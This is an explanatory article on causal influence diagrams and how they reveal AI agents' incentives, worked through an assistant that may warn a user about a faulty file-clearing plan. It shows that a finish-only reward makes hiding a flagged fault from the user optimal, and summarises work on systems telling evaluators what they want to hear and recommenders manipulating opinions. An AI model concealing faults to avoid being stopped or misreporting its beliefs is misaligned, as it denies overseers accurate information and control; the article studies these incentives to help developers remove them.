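# Causal models and interventions in decision problems for AI agents

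## Causal graphs, interventions and decision diagrams

A causal model is a mathematical description of which parts of a system affect which others, and how. Economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists use such models to predict what a tax, a drug or a design change would do. The field began in the 1920s with the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). Since 2019 a group of AI safety researchers has applied the same tools to artificial agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of an objective. Many of the questions people have about an agent are causal, such as whether it influences a user's opinions or responds to an instruction. In the opening post of the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues say that intention, harm, manipulation and fairness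 also depend on causation.

A causal influence diagram represents an agent's decision problem as a graph showing what the agent knows, what it can change, and what it is trying to achieve. Building one takes a few steps, and we use the same small example for all of them.

An AI assistant has drawn up a plan for a routine job, such as clearing out a user's old files. The plan may contain a fault. The assistant runs a self-check and then either warns the user or keeps quiet. The user, who can also see an activity log, decides whether to stop the assistant before it carries out the plan.

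### Variables, parents and functions

Six variables describe the situation. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no, except the score. The numbers are illustrative.

| Variable | Meaning | Parents | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ | the plan contains a fault | none | $F = E_F$, where $E_F$ is 1 with probability 0.2 |
| $C$ | the self-check flags a fault | $F$ | $C = F \times E_C$, where $E_C$ is 1 with probability 0.5 |
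| $L$ | an error appears in the log | $F$ | $L = F \times E_L$, where $E_L$ is 1 with probability 0.6 |
| $W$ | the assistant warns the user | $C$ | $W = C$ |
| $S$ | the user stops the assistant | $W$, $L$ | $S = \max(L,\ W \times E_S)$, where $E_S$ is 1 with probability 0.5 |
| $U$ | the assistant's score | $F$, $W$, $S$ | $U = (1-S)(10-30F) - W$ |

The self-check catches half of all faults and raises no false alarms. The assistant warns the user exactly when the check flags something. The user always stops the assistant on seeing an error in the log, and stops it half the time when there is only a warning. Completing a sound plan scores 10 points, completing a faulty one loses 20, and stopping either scores zero. Each warning subtracts one point because it interrupts the user.

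The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its parents, which are the variables in its function. A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point, so $C \leftarrow F \rightarrow L$ is a path. A directed path follows the arrows forwards. For example, $F \rightarrow C \rightarrow W \rightarrow S$ is a directed path, which makes $S$ a descendant of $F$. No directed path may lead from a variable back to itself. The graph holds strictly less information than the table, since it shows that $S$ depends on $W$ but not how. Whether one variable directly affects another also depends on which variables the model includes. If the self-check were left out, $F$ would become a parent of $W$.

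The $E$ terms are the exogenous variables, which stand for everything the model leaves out, such as whether the user is in a hurry. A structural causal model consists of the variables in the graph, one exogenous variable and one function for each of them, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. $W$ and $U$ have exogenous variables too, but their functions don't depend on them. All the randomness is in the exogenous variables, so their values determine the values of all the other variables.

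*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which supplies most of the definitions used here, assumes that the exogenous variables are independent of one another. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. The difference matters when something outside the graph affects two variables in it. If difficult jobs made both the self-check and the log less reliable, $E_C$ and $E_L$ would be correlated, and the modeller would have to add difficulty as a variable or allow the correlation.

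### Seeing, setting, and asking what would have happened

In the model, the probability that the user stops the assistant when there is no warning is about 7%, 12% or 75%, depending on which of three readings of the question is meant.

Suppose first that someone merely observes that no warning came. Conditioning on this observation means looking only at the jobs without a warning. Out of 1,000 jobs, 200 have a faulty plan. The self-check flags 100 of those, and the assistant warns about them. That leaves 900 jobs without a warning, of which 100 are faulty. In 60 of those 100, the log shows an error and the user steps in. So $P(S=1 \mid W=0) = 60/900$, or about 0.07. This probability is low largely because a plan is less likely to be faulty when no warning came.

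Now suppose an engineer disables the warning function. The absence of a warning is then no evidence about the plan, because no warning would come either way. All 200 faulty plans go ahead without a warning, the log reveals 120 of them, and the user stops 120 jobs in 1,000, so $P(S=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(W=0)) = 0.12$. Formally, the intervention $\mathrm{do}(X=x)$ replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function, and the distribution over the exogenous variables, unchanged. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into $X$, and the change can affect only descendants of $X$. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the point with two dice. If the sum of the dice is 2, the difference between them is certainly 0, but if somebody misreports the sum as 2, the chance that the difference is 0 stays at one in six.

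The counterfactual reading concerns a particular case. The assistant warned and the user stopped it. Would the user have stopped it anyway, had there been no warning? Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, computes such quantities in three steps:

1. Abduction: use the evidence to update beliefs about the exogenous variables. A warning means the plan was faulty. Given a fault and a warning, the user stops the assistant in 80 cases out of 100, and in 60 of those 80 the log also showed an error.
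2. Action: replace the function for $W$ with the constant 0.
3. Prediction: run the altered model with the updated beliefs. The user still steps in exactly when the log shows an error, which has probability 60/80.

So $P(S_{W=0}=1 \mid W=1, S=1) = 0.75$, where $S_{W=0}$ is the value $S$ would have taken under $\mathrm{do}(W=0)$. The fault stays in place in this counterfactual. Structural counterfactuals exclude backtracking, which is reasoning from effect to cause, as in "had it not warned, the plan would probably have been sound".

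Observing who takes an action and intervening to set that action can even favor opposite choices. In a medical model by Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet survival would be 25% if everybody were given the drug and 40% if nobody were. The doctors in the model prescribe the drug to patients with a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died.

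In general, more data cannot close these gaps. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, some questions about interventions cannot be answered from observations alone, and some questions about counterfactuals cannot be answered even from interventions. In one of their examples, a treatment $X$ and a recovery $Y$ look like two independent fair coins in both of two models, so observation cannot distinguish the models. Yet forcing $X=1$ leaves the chance of recovery at 1/2 in one model and raises it to 3/4 in the other. Similarly, we cannot tell from an assistant's past logs alone what users would do if the warnings stopped. The arrows in the causal graph have to come from an experiment or from knowledge of how the system works.

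A warning lowers the score by one point, but it may also lead the user to stop the job. The analysis of incentives depends on separating these two effects, which a nested counterfactual does. In a job where the plan was faulty, the log was clean, the assistant warned and the user heeded the warning, the score was −1. Without the warning the faulty plan would have gone through, so $U_{W=0} = -20$. The nested counterfactual $U_{S_{W=0}}$ is the score if the assistant had still warned, but the user had responded as she would have without a warning. We compute it by finding $s$, the value of $S$ under $\mathrm{do}(W=0)$, then returning to the original model and finding $U$ under $\mathrm{do}(S=s)$. The result is −21, which combines the −20 for a failed job with the one-point penalty for warning. The 20-point difference between −1 and −21 is the warning's effect through the user's decision alone.

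### Chains, forks and colliders

The graph alone, without any numbers, determines whether learning one variable could be informative about another. The test for this, called d-separation, checks whether a given set of known variables blocks every path between the two, and three small patterns cover every case.

In a chain such as $F \rightarrow C \rightarrow W$, the fault $F$ and the warning $W$ are correlated. But anyone who already knows the self-check result $C$ learns nothing more about the fault from the warning, because knowing $C$, the middle variable, blocks the path.

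A fork has a common cause in the middle, as in $C \leftarrow F \rightarrow L$. The self-check and the log do not affect each other, but seeing a flag from the check raises the probability of an error in the log from 0.12 to 0.6, because a fault in the plan makes both more likely. Once we know that the plan is faulty, the probability is 0.6 with or without the flag, so knowing the middle variable blocks the path here too.

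A collider, by contrast, blocks a path as long as its value is unknown. In $W \rightarrow S \leftarrow L$, the collider is the user's decision $S$, where the two arrows meet. Among the 200 faulty plans, the log shows an error in 60%, whether or not the assistant warned. Among the faulty plans that the user stopped, the log shows an error in 75% of those with a warning and in all of those without one, since nothing else could have prompted the user to stop them. Learning the effect has made its two causes informative about each other. Learning a descendant of the collider, such as whether the job was ever finished, also opens the path.

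A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in it. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. For example, knowing $W$ blocks the chain from the self-check to the user's decision, $C \rightarrow W \rightarrow S$, but leaves the path $C \leftarrow F \rightarrow L \rightarrow S$ open. Knowing $L$ as well blocks this second path, so $W$ and $L$ together d-separate $C$ from $S$.

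Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013) show in *d-Separation* that if a set d-separates two variables, they are independent given that set in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If it does not, at least one fitting distribution makes them dependent given that set. An open path therefore shows only that dependence is possible, since particular probabilities can cancel it out. Geiger and colleagues also give an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows, so the test is fast even on large graphs.

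### Decisions, utilities and policies

So far we have treated the assistant's warning as another mechanism, with the fixed function $W = C$. In a decision problem, that function has to be chosen.

Influence diagrams, which represent decision problems, come from management science. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, by Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, traces their first use to 1973. Analysts at the Stanford Research Institute were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to see whether the region deserved more intelligence resources. In a standard textbook example, an oil prospector must decide whether to pay for a seismic test and then whether to drill. Rectangles represent decisions, ovals represent chance variables, and diamonds represent utilities, the quantities the decision-maker wants to maximise.

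An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which marks something the decision-maker knows when choosing. In the example, $W$ becomes the decision node and $U$ the utility node. The arrow $C \rightarrow W$ becomes an information link, since the assistant sees the result of its self-check but not the fault itself or the log. The user's decision $S$ remains a chance node because the diagram describes the assistant's problem, in which the user is part of the environment.

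A causal influence diagram adds the substantive assumption that its arrows represent real causal relations. In *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, Heckerman and Shachter (2013) judge ordinary influence diagrams inadequate for representing causal dependence and propose a restricted form that does better. That form supports counterfactuals only downstream of the decision, and Everitt and colleagues require more. For example, it doesn't cover whether the assistant would have acted differently had the plan been sound, because the plan's soundness is upstream of the decision.

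Adding functions and exogenous variables to the diagram gives what Everitt and colleagues call a structural causal influence model. This is a structural causal model in which the decision node has no function. A policy supplies this function. It is a rule that assigns a decision to each possible observation, and it may include some randomness. When there are several decisions, a policy consists of one such rule for each, as *Human Control (2023)* sets out. Adding a policy produces an ordinary structural causal model, so every tool described above applies. The policy $W = C$ gives exactly the model in the table.

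The probability of a stop given an observed silence depends on the policy. It is 0.07 under "warn if flagged", 0.12 under "never warn", where silence carries no information, and 0.6 under the perverse rule "warn unless flagged", where silence means that the check has found a fault. The probability under $\mathrm{do}(W=0)$ is 0.12 in all three cases, because the intervention overrides the policy. Philosophers dispute whether an agent weighing its own options should treat them as interventions. To distinguish a change the agent can adapt to from one that takes it by surprise, modellers sometimes add mechanism variables, which are extra nodes that represent the rule behind another variable.

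The expected utility of a policy $\pi$, written $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$, is the average of $U$ in the model that the policy completes. An optimal policy maximizes this average. The assistant has one yes-or-no observation and one yes-or-no choice, so it has four deterministic policies. The table below gives the expected utility of each under two definitions of $U$. In the middle column, $U$ is the original score. In the right-hand column, the developers reward any finished job with 10 points, faulty or not, which removes the arrow from $F$ to $U$.

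| Policy | Original score | Score for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Warn if flagged | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| Warn unless flagged | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Always warn | 2.2 | 3.4 |

The best policy under the original score is to pass on what the self-check finds, but under the other score it is to stay silent, because warnings lead users to stop jobs and a stopped job scores nothing. Silence would still be best without the penalty for interrupting the user, since removing it would raise the score of "warn if flagged" only to 8.6.

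### From advice to prediction

In 1973, an analyst would have used an influence diagram to help clients make their own decisions. The analyst would ask clients for their beliefs and preferences, put them into the diagram, and report the best course of action. In *Influence Diagrams*, a reprint of the paper that introduced the method, Howard and Matheson (2005) stress that people with no technical training can read the diagram as easily as a computer can process it.

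Everitt and colleagues "invert the perspective" by using the diagrams to understand and predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained to optimise an objective. The mathematics stays the same, but the parts of the diagram have different meanings. The utility node now represents the training objective, which may be a poor proxy for what anyone wants. The person who draws the diagram is no longer the decision-maker and may find the optimal policy alarming. Someone who computes that silence scores 8.8 concludes that a well-trained assistant will probably keep silent, not that it ought to, and that the developers should change the objective or the information the assistant receives.

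Such a forecast assumes that training has produced a near-optimal policy and that the graph's arrows are correct. Everitt and colleagues concede that the causal relationships must be known, but add that these often follow directly from how developers set up the agent and its objective. They also point out that the graph alone cannot rank incentives by strength. Still, according to Everitt, Carey and colleagues in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, the graph without any probabilities is in many cases enough to infer important aspects of an agent's incentives. Their free software library, PyCID, computes optimal policies and runs the d-separation test.

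*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal diagram to model an AI system that answers questions about the weather. The system reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, which have information links to its answer. Sunshine influences those measurements, but neither the system nor its developers observe it directly. Because the developers cannot grade answers against sunshine itself, the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility node. The system may therefore learn to give the answers its evaluators would mark as true instead of the answers it believes. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can rule this out with certainty, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

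## Choosing the variables, arrows and decision points

The file-clearing assistant example began with six variables already chosen. In practice, the modeller must choose them and decide which arrows to draw, which nodes are decisions and whose decisions they are. To study a change to the system, the modeller must also specify whether the agents know of the change when they choose their policies. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a diagram that fits the data but wrongly predicts what the agent will do.

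### Variables that someone can measure and set

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives some practical rules for choosing variables. A variable should stand for something that matters in itself or that an agent could use as a means of influence. Its values should cover every possibility without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another by logic alone. For example, a diagram should not contain both "the user stops the assistant" and "the user stops the assistant within a minute", because nobody can set the second to yes and the first to no. It must also be clear how to measure the variable and intervene on it.

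A variable that is too coarse breaks the last rule. Suppose the assistant can warn users with a pop-up, which they heed 80% of the time, or a banner, which they heed 20% of the time. If it has used the two equally often, users have heeded half of all warnings, which matches the figure in the model. But "set $W$ to 1" has no definite effect, because an engineer who forces a pop-up will measure 80% and one who forces a banner will measure 20%. When two experiments set the same variable to the same value and get different results, the variable needs splitting. The split also helps predict behaviour. If the developers required the assistant to warn but rewarded it only for finishing jobs, it would do best to pick the banner, and a diagram with a single yes-or-no $W$ cannot represent that choice.

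Leaving out a common cause is harder to notice, because each function can look right on its own. Suppose half of all faults are easy to spot. The self-check and the log both catch every easy fault, but the check catches none of the hard ones and the log catches one in five. Overall, the check catches 50% of faults and the log 60%, as in the original table. But every fault the check flags now also appears in the log, so the user would have stopped the job without the warning. The score for "warn if flagged" falls from 6.7 to 6.3, below the 6.4 for never warning, so the best policy changes.

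This error shows up as a dependence between the check and the log. The graph implies that they are independent among faulty plans, but the log shows an error for all of the flagged faults and only 20% of the unflagged ones. Adding the difficulty of the fault as a variable corrects the graph.

### Arrows, and why fitting the data is not enough

The modeller can settle the arrows by experiment, but not by observation alone. The modeller holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two and watches the other. With no warning and a clean log, the user lets the job run whether or not the plan is faulty, so $F$ does not affect $S$ directly. With a faulty plan and a clean log, adding a warning raises the chance of a stop from 0 to 0.5, so $W$ affects $S$ directly. Kenton and colleagues call this method leave-one-out causal discovery. It recovers the correct graph whenever the modeller can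 set every variable.

Without such experiments, a modeller might settle for any diagram that matches what the system does. This is risky because two diagrams can produce the same joint distribution under every policy but imply different incentives. Everitt and colleagues give two pairs of such diagrams in an appendix.

In their first pair, one diagram has an arrow from a variable $X$ to the utility and the other lacks it. The assistant example allows a similar pair. Suppose the user always heeds warnings, so that $S = \max(L, W)$. A modeller can then calculate the score from $F$, $L$ and $W$, replacing $S$ with $\max(L, W)$, and delete the arrow from $S$ to $U$. The two diagrams give the same probability for every outcome under any policy the assistant follows, but they give different results if someone disconnects the stop button, $\mathrm{do}(S=0)$. In the true diagram the score changes,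 because the assistant gains and loses points through the user's decision. In the other diagram the user's decision does not affect the score, so the assistant would appear to have no reason to influence it.

The second pair differs in the direction of an arrow upstream of the decision. In the example, the fault causes the flag, $F \rightarrow C$. A modeller could reverse the arrow by letting the check flag 10% of jobs at random, then making the plan faulty in every flagged job and in one in nine unflagged jobs. All four policies would keep the same scores. But repairing the plan would remove the flag, and therefore the warning, only in the true diagram. In the reversed diagram it would change neither, so the assistant's behaviour would appear not to respond to faults.

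All four of Everitt and colleagues' diagrams meet Heckerman and Shachter's older, weaker standard. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman, 2013) had already used the name "causal influence diagram" for diagrams of this weaker kind, so the term does not guarantee the stronger property. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, by Heckerman and Shachter, sets out a related standard called canonical form. Every chance variable that the decision can affect must be a descendant of a decision node, and every such descendant must be a deterministic function of its parents. To meet the second condition, the modeller moves the randomness into mapping variables, which record how something would respond to each possible cause. A mapping variable for the user would record, for each job, whether she would stop it with a warning and whether she would stop it without one. In the original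 example, she would stop 60% of faulty plans either way and 20% only if warned, and she would let the other 20% through regardless.

Neither condition constrains the direction of arrows upstream of the decision or requires an arrow between two variables that both descend from it. This is an advantage for Heckerman and Shachter's purpose. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* defines cause relative to a set of decisions, so that a decision-maker need not find a causal explanation for every dependence. Someone deciding whether to warn only needs to know what each policy leads to, which either diagram in a pair shows. Predicting what a trained agent will try to influence or react to also requires knowing the effects of interventions on other variables. Everitt and colleagues point out that the weaker standard becomes the full one if the modeller gives every variable an extra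 decision node as a parent, representing a way someone could change that variable.

### Mechanism variables

A mechanism variable is an added parent that specifies how a variable depends on its other parents. Each original variable, now called an object-level variable, has exactly one mechanism variable. In the example, $\tilde{C}$ stands for the self-check's detection rate, $\tilde{S}$ for how the user responds to warnings and log entries, and $\tilde{W}$ for the assistant's decision rule.

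Kenton and colleagues explain the difference between the two levels by imagining that the situation repeats many times. An intervention on an object-level variable affects a single round, after all learning has finished. An intervention on a mechanism affects every round, so a learner can adapt to it. Suppose users start ignoring warnings. If this happens in one job, the assistant cannot know about it and warns as before. If it happens in every job and the developers retrain the assistant, "warn if flagged" now scores 6.3 and "never warn" scores 6.4, so the assistant learns not to warn. Because its decision rule changes in response to the user's, the modeller draws an arrow from $\tilde{S}$ to $\tilde{W}$. The user acts after the assistant, so this arrow runs against the order of events. Arrows between mechanisms may also form loops, which are not allowed in the object-level graph.

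Keeping the levels apart prevents confusion about what the agent observes. Langlois and Everitt earlier modelled agents whose actions a human can override, and they drew the agent's policy as an ordinary node with an arrow into it from the override. The diagram seemed to imply that the agent sees the override before it acts. Kenton and colleagues redraw it with an arrow between mechanisms, so that the agent does not observe the override when choosing, but its decision rule can adapt to how overrides work. Some accounts of rival decision theories use the same two levels, and place the agent's choice either at the decision or at the rule behind it.

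Much of causal machine learning assumes that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, which conflicts with drawing arrows between mechanisms. The assumption suits physical laws. For example, countries differ in altitude, but temperature depends on altitude in the same way in all of them. According to Kenton and colleagues, the assumption fails for any agent's decision rule, so methods that rely on it may be unsafe for social data or for data from reinforcement learning agents during training.

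### Which nodes are decisions

The developers of an assistant usually know where it makes decisions. In a larger system, with several trained parts and people, the decision points may not be obvious. Kenton and colleagues propose an experimental test for identifying agents, based on the idea that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

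In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and decides to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position $X$ matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets it. The mouse gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. The procedure starts with unlabelled nodes.

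1. Change each mechanism in turn and see which others respond. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, a mouse that has learned this goes left. If the ice makes it slip 75% of the time, it again does better to choose left. Both $\tilde{U}$ and $\tilde{X}$ therefore get arrows to $\tilde{D}$.
2. For each of these arrows, cut the first variable off from its own effects and repeat the test. If the mouse's chance of getting the cheese no longer depends on its position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means to an end. $U$ has no effects to cut off, so the response to the cheese's location remains.
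3. Cut the responding variable off from its effects. If the mouse's position no longer depends on its choice, the mouse has no reason to respond to the location of the cheese. The response disappears, which means that the mouse had been adapting for the sake of what its choice would bring about.
4. Label the nodes. An arrow that survives step 2 and disappears in step 3 is called terminal. It leads from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. Here only $\tilde{U} \rightarrow \tilde{D}$ qualifies, so $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility and $X$ is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

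Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the correct diagram under five assumptions. Each connected group of decisions and utilities must belong to one agent and contain at least one of each. Agents must choose optimally in every situation, including after each experimental change. When two rules are equally good, an agent must always break the tie the same way. Terminal arrows may point only into the mechanisms of decisions. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

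For trained systems, the most demanding assumption is that the agent chooses optimally. If retraining is too short for the assistant to discover that users now ignore warnings, the test will miss a real decision. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds a decision if the available changes alter the agent's best policy and the agent can respond, but it may also mislabel other things as decisions. A proof shows that agents that adapt well enough to such changes must have learned a causal model of their surroundings.

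Under this test, whether something is an agent depends on what the modeller counts as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat does not adapt, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. Similarly, the training process of a reinforcement learning system usually passes the test, but the finished policy usually fails because it no longer learns.

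Whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility also depends on which other variables the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues consider the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller keeps the blueprint but leaves out correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility. Each description is reasonable, but if the modeller omits the real objective, its nearest cause will appear as the utility.

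*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the more basic objection that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with some variables marked as mechanisms or with none, and the procedure finds an agent only in the first version. The paper's alternative works in ordinary causal models and treats utilities as hypothetical mental states that the modeller adds. The idea of repeated rounds partly answers the objection, since there is a real difference between a change that a learner can adapt to and one that it cannot. Where nothing repeats and nobody retrains the system, the modeller must judge which variables are mechanisms.

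### Whose decisions they are

Treating an agent as part of the environment can hide a system's objective. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and its objective is to make those estimates accurate. The actor picks the action with the highest estimate. That action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward.

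The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that this actor-critic system could reasonably be drawn with the critic as the only agent. The state and the reward then do not lie on any path from the critic's decision to its utility, so by the standard analysis the system is not trying to influence them, though in an ordinary sense it plainly is. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies two agents, because the actor's rule changes in response to changes in the critic's estimates, so the single-agent analysis does not apply. They also accept a coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent, where the incentive to influence the state and the reward reappears.

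The procedure can fail when agents share a goal. In an assistance game, a human and a robot have the same utility, but only the human knows what it is. This violates the first assumption, and the procedure attributes every decision to a single agent.

A similar problem arises when a diagram treats people's behavior as fixed. In the file-clearing example, the user heeds half of all warnings whatever the assistant's policy. Suppose instead that she learns what a warning means. She gains 10 points from a sound job and loses 20 from a faulty one, so she stops a job whenever the chance of a fault is above one in three. The table shows the assistant's original score with each kind of user.

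| Policy | User with fixed habits | User who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Warn if flagged | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Warn unless flagged | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Always warn | 2.2 | 5.4 |

Constant warnings score very badly in the first column because the user keeps stopping sound jobs. A user who adapts soon ignores them, and the only loss is the one-point penalty for each interruption. She can also use "warn unless flagged", since she learns that no warning means a problem. To find out which column applies, the developers can change the assistant's policy for long enough that users could adapt, then check whether they respond differently to an identical warning. If they do, there is an arrow from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{S}$, and the user needs a decision node and a utility of her own.

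An adapting human can also be harder to spot in a diagram. Everitt and colleagues proposed a content recommender that earns reward for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Their diagram has no path from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the utility, so they concluded that the recommender has no incentive to manipulate those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the click model comes from. If developers train it on past behaviour, as they commonly do, it reflects how people's opinions shift in response to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the predicted clicks would change, and this would change the recommender's policy.

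The original paper warned that the click model must not include such effects, but its diagram would look the same whether or not the model included them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a modeller can trust an incentive analysis based on the graph alone only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows.

### Changes that agents know about, and changes they do not

When a diagram contains several agents, it matters who knows about an intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends causal influence diagrams to this case. In a causal game, each decision and utility node belongs to one agent, and the game becomes an ordinary causal model once all the agents have chosen policies. The modeller must also specify how agents choose, usually by assuming a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies in which no agent could do better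 by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, so a question about the effect of an intervention can have several answers.

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if the agents know about it when they choose their policies, and post-policy if they do not, regardless of the order in which the agents move. In the diagram, a pre-policy intervention sets a mechanism variable and a post-policy intervention sets an object-level one.

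They illustrate it with a job market in which half of the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. The hiring system's only input is whether a worker went to university. Getting a job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. In one equilibrium, every worker goes to university and the firm hires only graduates, so the workers' average payoff is 3.5.

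Suppose a lottery sends a random half of the workers to university and keeps the other half out. If the firm knows about the lottery in advance, it can no longer learn anything about a worker from a degree. Hiring everyone brings it 0.5 per applicant and rejecting everyone brings −0.5, so it hires everyone, and workers' average payoff rises to 4.25. If the firm does not know, it continues to hire only graduates. Half of the workers pay for a degree and get a job, the other half get nothing, and the average falls to 1.75. The size of this loss depends on the initial equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the firm would also hire 60% of non-graduates if there were any, and the unannounced lottery would then leave workers with 3.25 on average.

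The table for the assistant contains a similar case. If the developers make the assistant warn every time, the score is 5.4 when users know this and 2.2 when they don't and keep their old habits.

Not every mechanism affects every decision rule. A worker who already knows how the firm hires doesn't need to know the firm's payoffs, so the model needs no arrow from the firm's payoffs to the worker's decision rule. Hammond and colleagues give a version of the d-separation test that uses the graph to identify such unnecessary arrows.

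Often only some agents know about a change. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, cover this case by building every intervention from four basic operations: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. They prove that the modeller can always arrange these operations in stages, undoing some if necessary, so that each agent's knowledge matches the game at one of the stages. The modeller then finds an equilibrium at each stage, fixes the policies of the agents who will learn nothing more, applies the next changes and repeats. This is generally too slow for large games.

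Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob, in which each year in prison counts as −1. They get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that one gets −5 and the other goes free. Normally both defect, for a total of −4. Suppose the authorities decide to release both prisoners if both cooperate, but tell only Alice. She now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and Mishra and colleagues assume that she picks between them at random. Bob doesn't know about the offer, so he defects. The average total is −4.5, so the more generous rule has made the prisoners worse off. If Alice realised that Bob was uninformed, she would defect and the total would stay at −4.

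### Relations that change over time

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in causal diagrams. Mechanism variables help in one special case, where an agent learns about a stable environment. Kenton and colleagues show this with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. They first draw two rounds separately, with arrows from the first round's option and reward to the second round's decision rule. They then remove the first round's option and reward, which leaves a direct arrow from the mechanism behind the reward to the decision rule, and merge the two rounds into one. This arrow between mechanisms summarises learning that took place over time, and it is accurate once the learning has settled down.

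If the environment keeps changing, a single diagram averages over different situations. Suppose users grow tired of warnings, heeding 90% of them in their first month and 10% in their sixth. When the self-check flags a fault, a warning saves 20 points, but only if the log is clean, which happens 40% of the time, and the user heeds the warning. If $h$ is the share of warnings that users heed, the warning is worth $0.4 \times 20 \times h - 1 = 8h - 1$ points. This is 6.2 points in the first month and −0.2 in the sixth, when silence would be better. A modeller who pools the data will use the average of 50%, which gives 3 points, and wrongly conclude that the assistant should always pass on a flag.

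This error appears when the modeller estimates the same function from early and late records and gets different answers. The modeller can fix it by drawing a separate copy of the variables for each period, with arrows for whatever carries over from one to the next. If the warnings themselves tire users out, an arrow runs from each month's warnings to the user's habits in later months. The assistant then has a reason to hold back minor warnings now so that users will heed serious ones later, and a diagram of a single job cannot represent that reason.

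## Finding and removing an agent's incentives

Once the variables and arrows are right, a modeller can work out from the diagram which variables an agent would benefit from knowing or controlling, which ones its decision responds to, and which ones it uses its decision to influence. Everitt and colleagues define an incentive for each case and give a test for it that uses only the diagram. The tests in the table apply to one agent making one decision $D$ to maximise a utility $U$.

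| Incentive | Meaning | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could score higher if it observed $X$ | With an information link $X \rightarrow D$ added, some path from $X$ to a utility downstream of $D$ is open, given $D$ and the other observations |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy reacts to changes in $X$ | A directed path runs from $X$ to $D$ after removal of uninformative links |
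| Value of control | The agent could score higher if it also chose the function for $X$ | A directed path runs from $X$ to $U$ after removal of uninformative links |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision changes the agent's utility by changing $X$ | A directed path runs from $D$ to $U$ through $X$ |

Each test is sound and complete. Soundness means that if a graph fails the test, no choice of functions and probabilities for that graph produces the incentive. Completeness means that if the graph passes, at least one choice produces it, so no other test based on the graph alone could correctly rule out more cases.

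### What the agent would gain from knowing

A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and rewards it for accuracy. The model's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school. In this hypothetical population, race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the quality of education, which determines the grade. Gender influences none of these.

Suppose half of the applicants went to a strong school, where 80% go on to earn high grades, and half to a weak one, where 40% do. A model that doesn't observe the school does best by predicting a high grade for everyone, which is right 60% of the time. If it observes the school, it can predict high grades for applicants from the strong school and low grades for the rest, which is right 70% of the time. The value of information is the difference between the best achievable scores with and without the observation,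 here 0.1.

The test gives the same result without the numbers. School passes because the path from school through education and grade to accuracy is open. Gender fails because its only path to accuracy runs through the prediction $D$, and conditioning on $D$ blocks it. An observation that fails the test is called nonrequisite. Deleting the links from all such observations produces the minimal reduction of the graph, which the response and control tests use.

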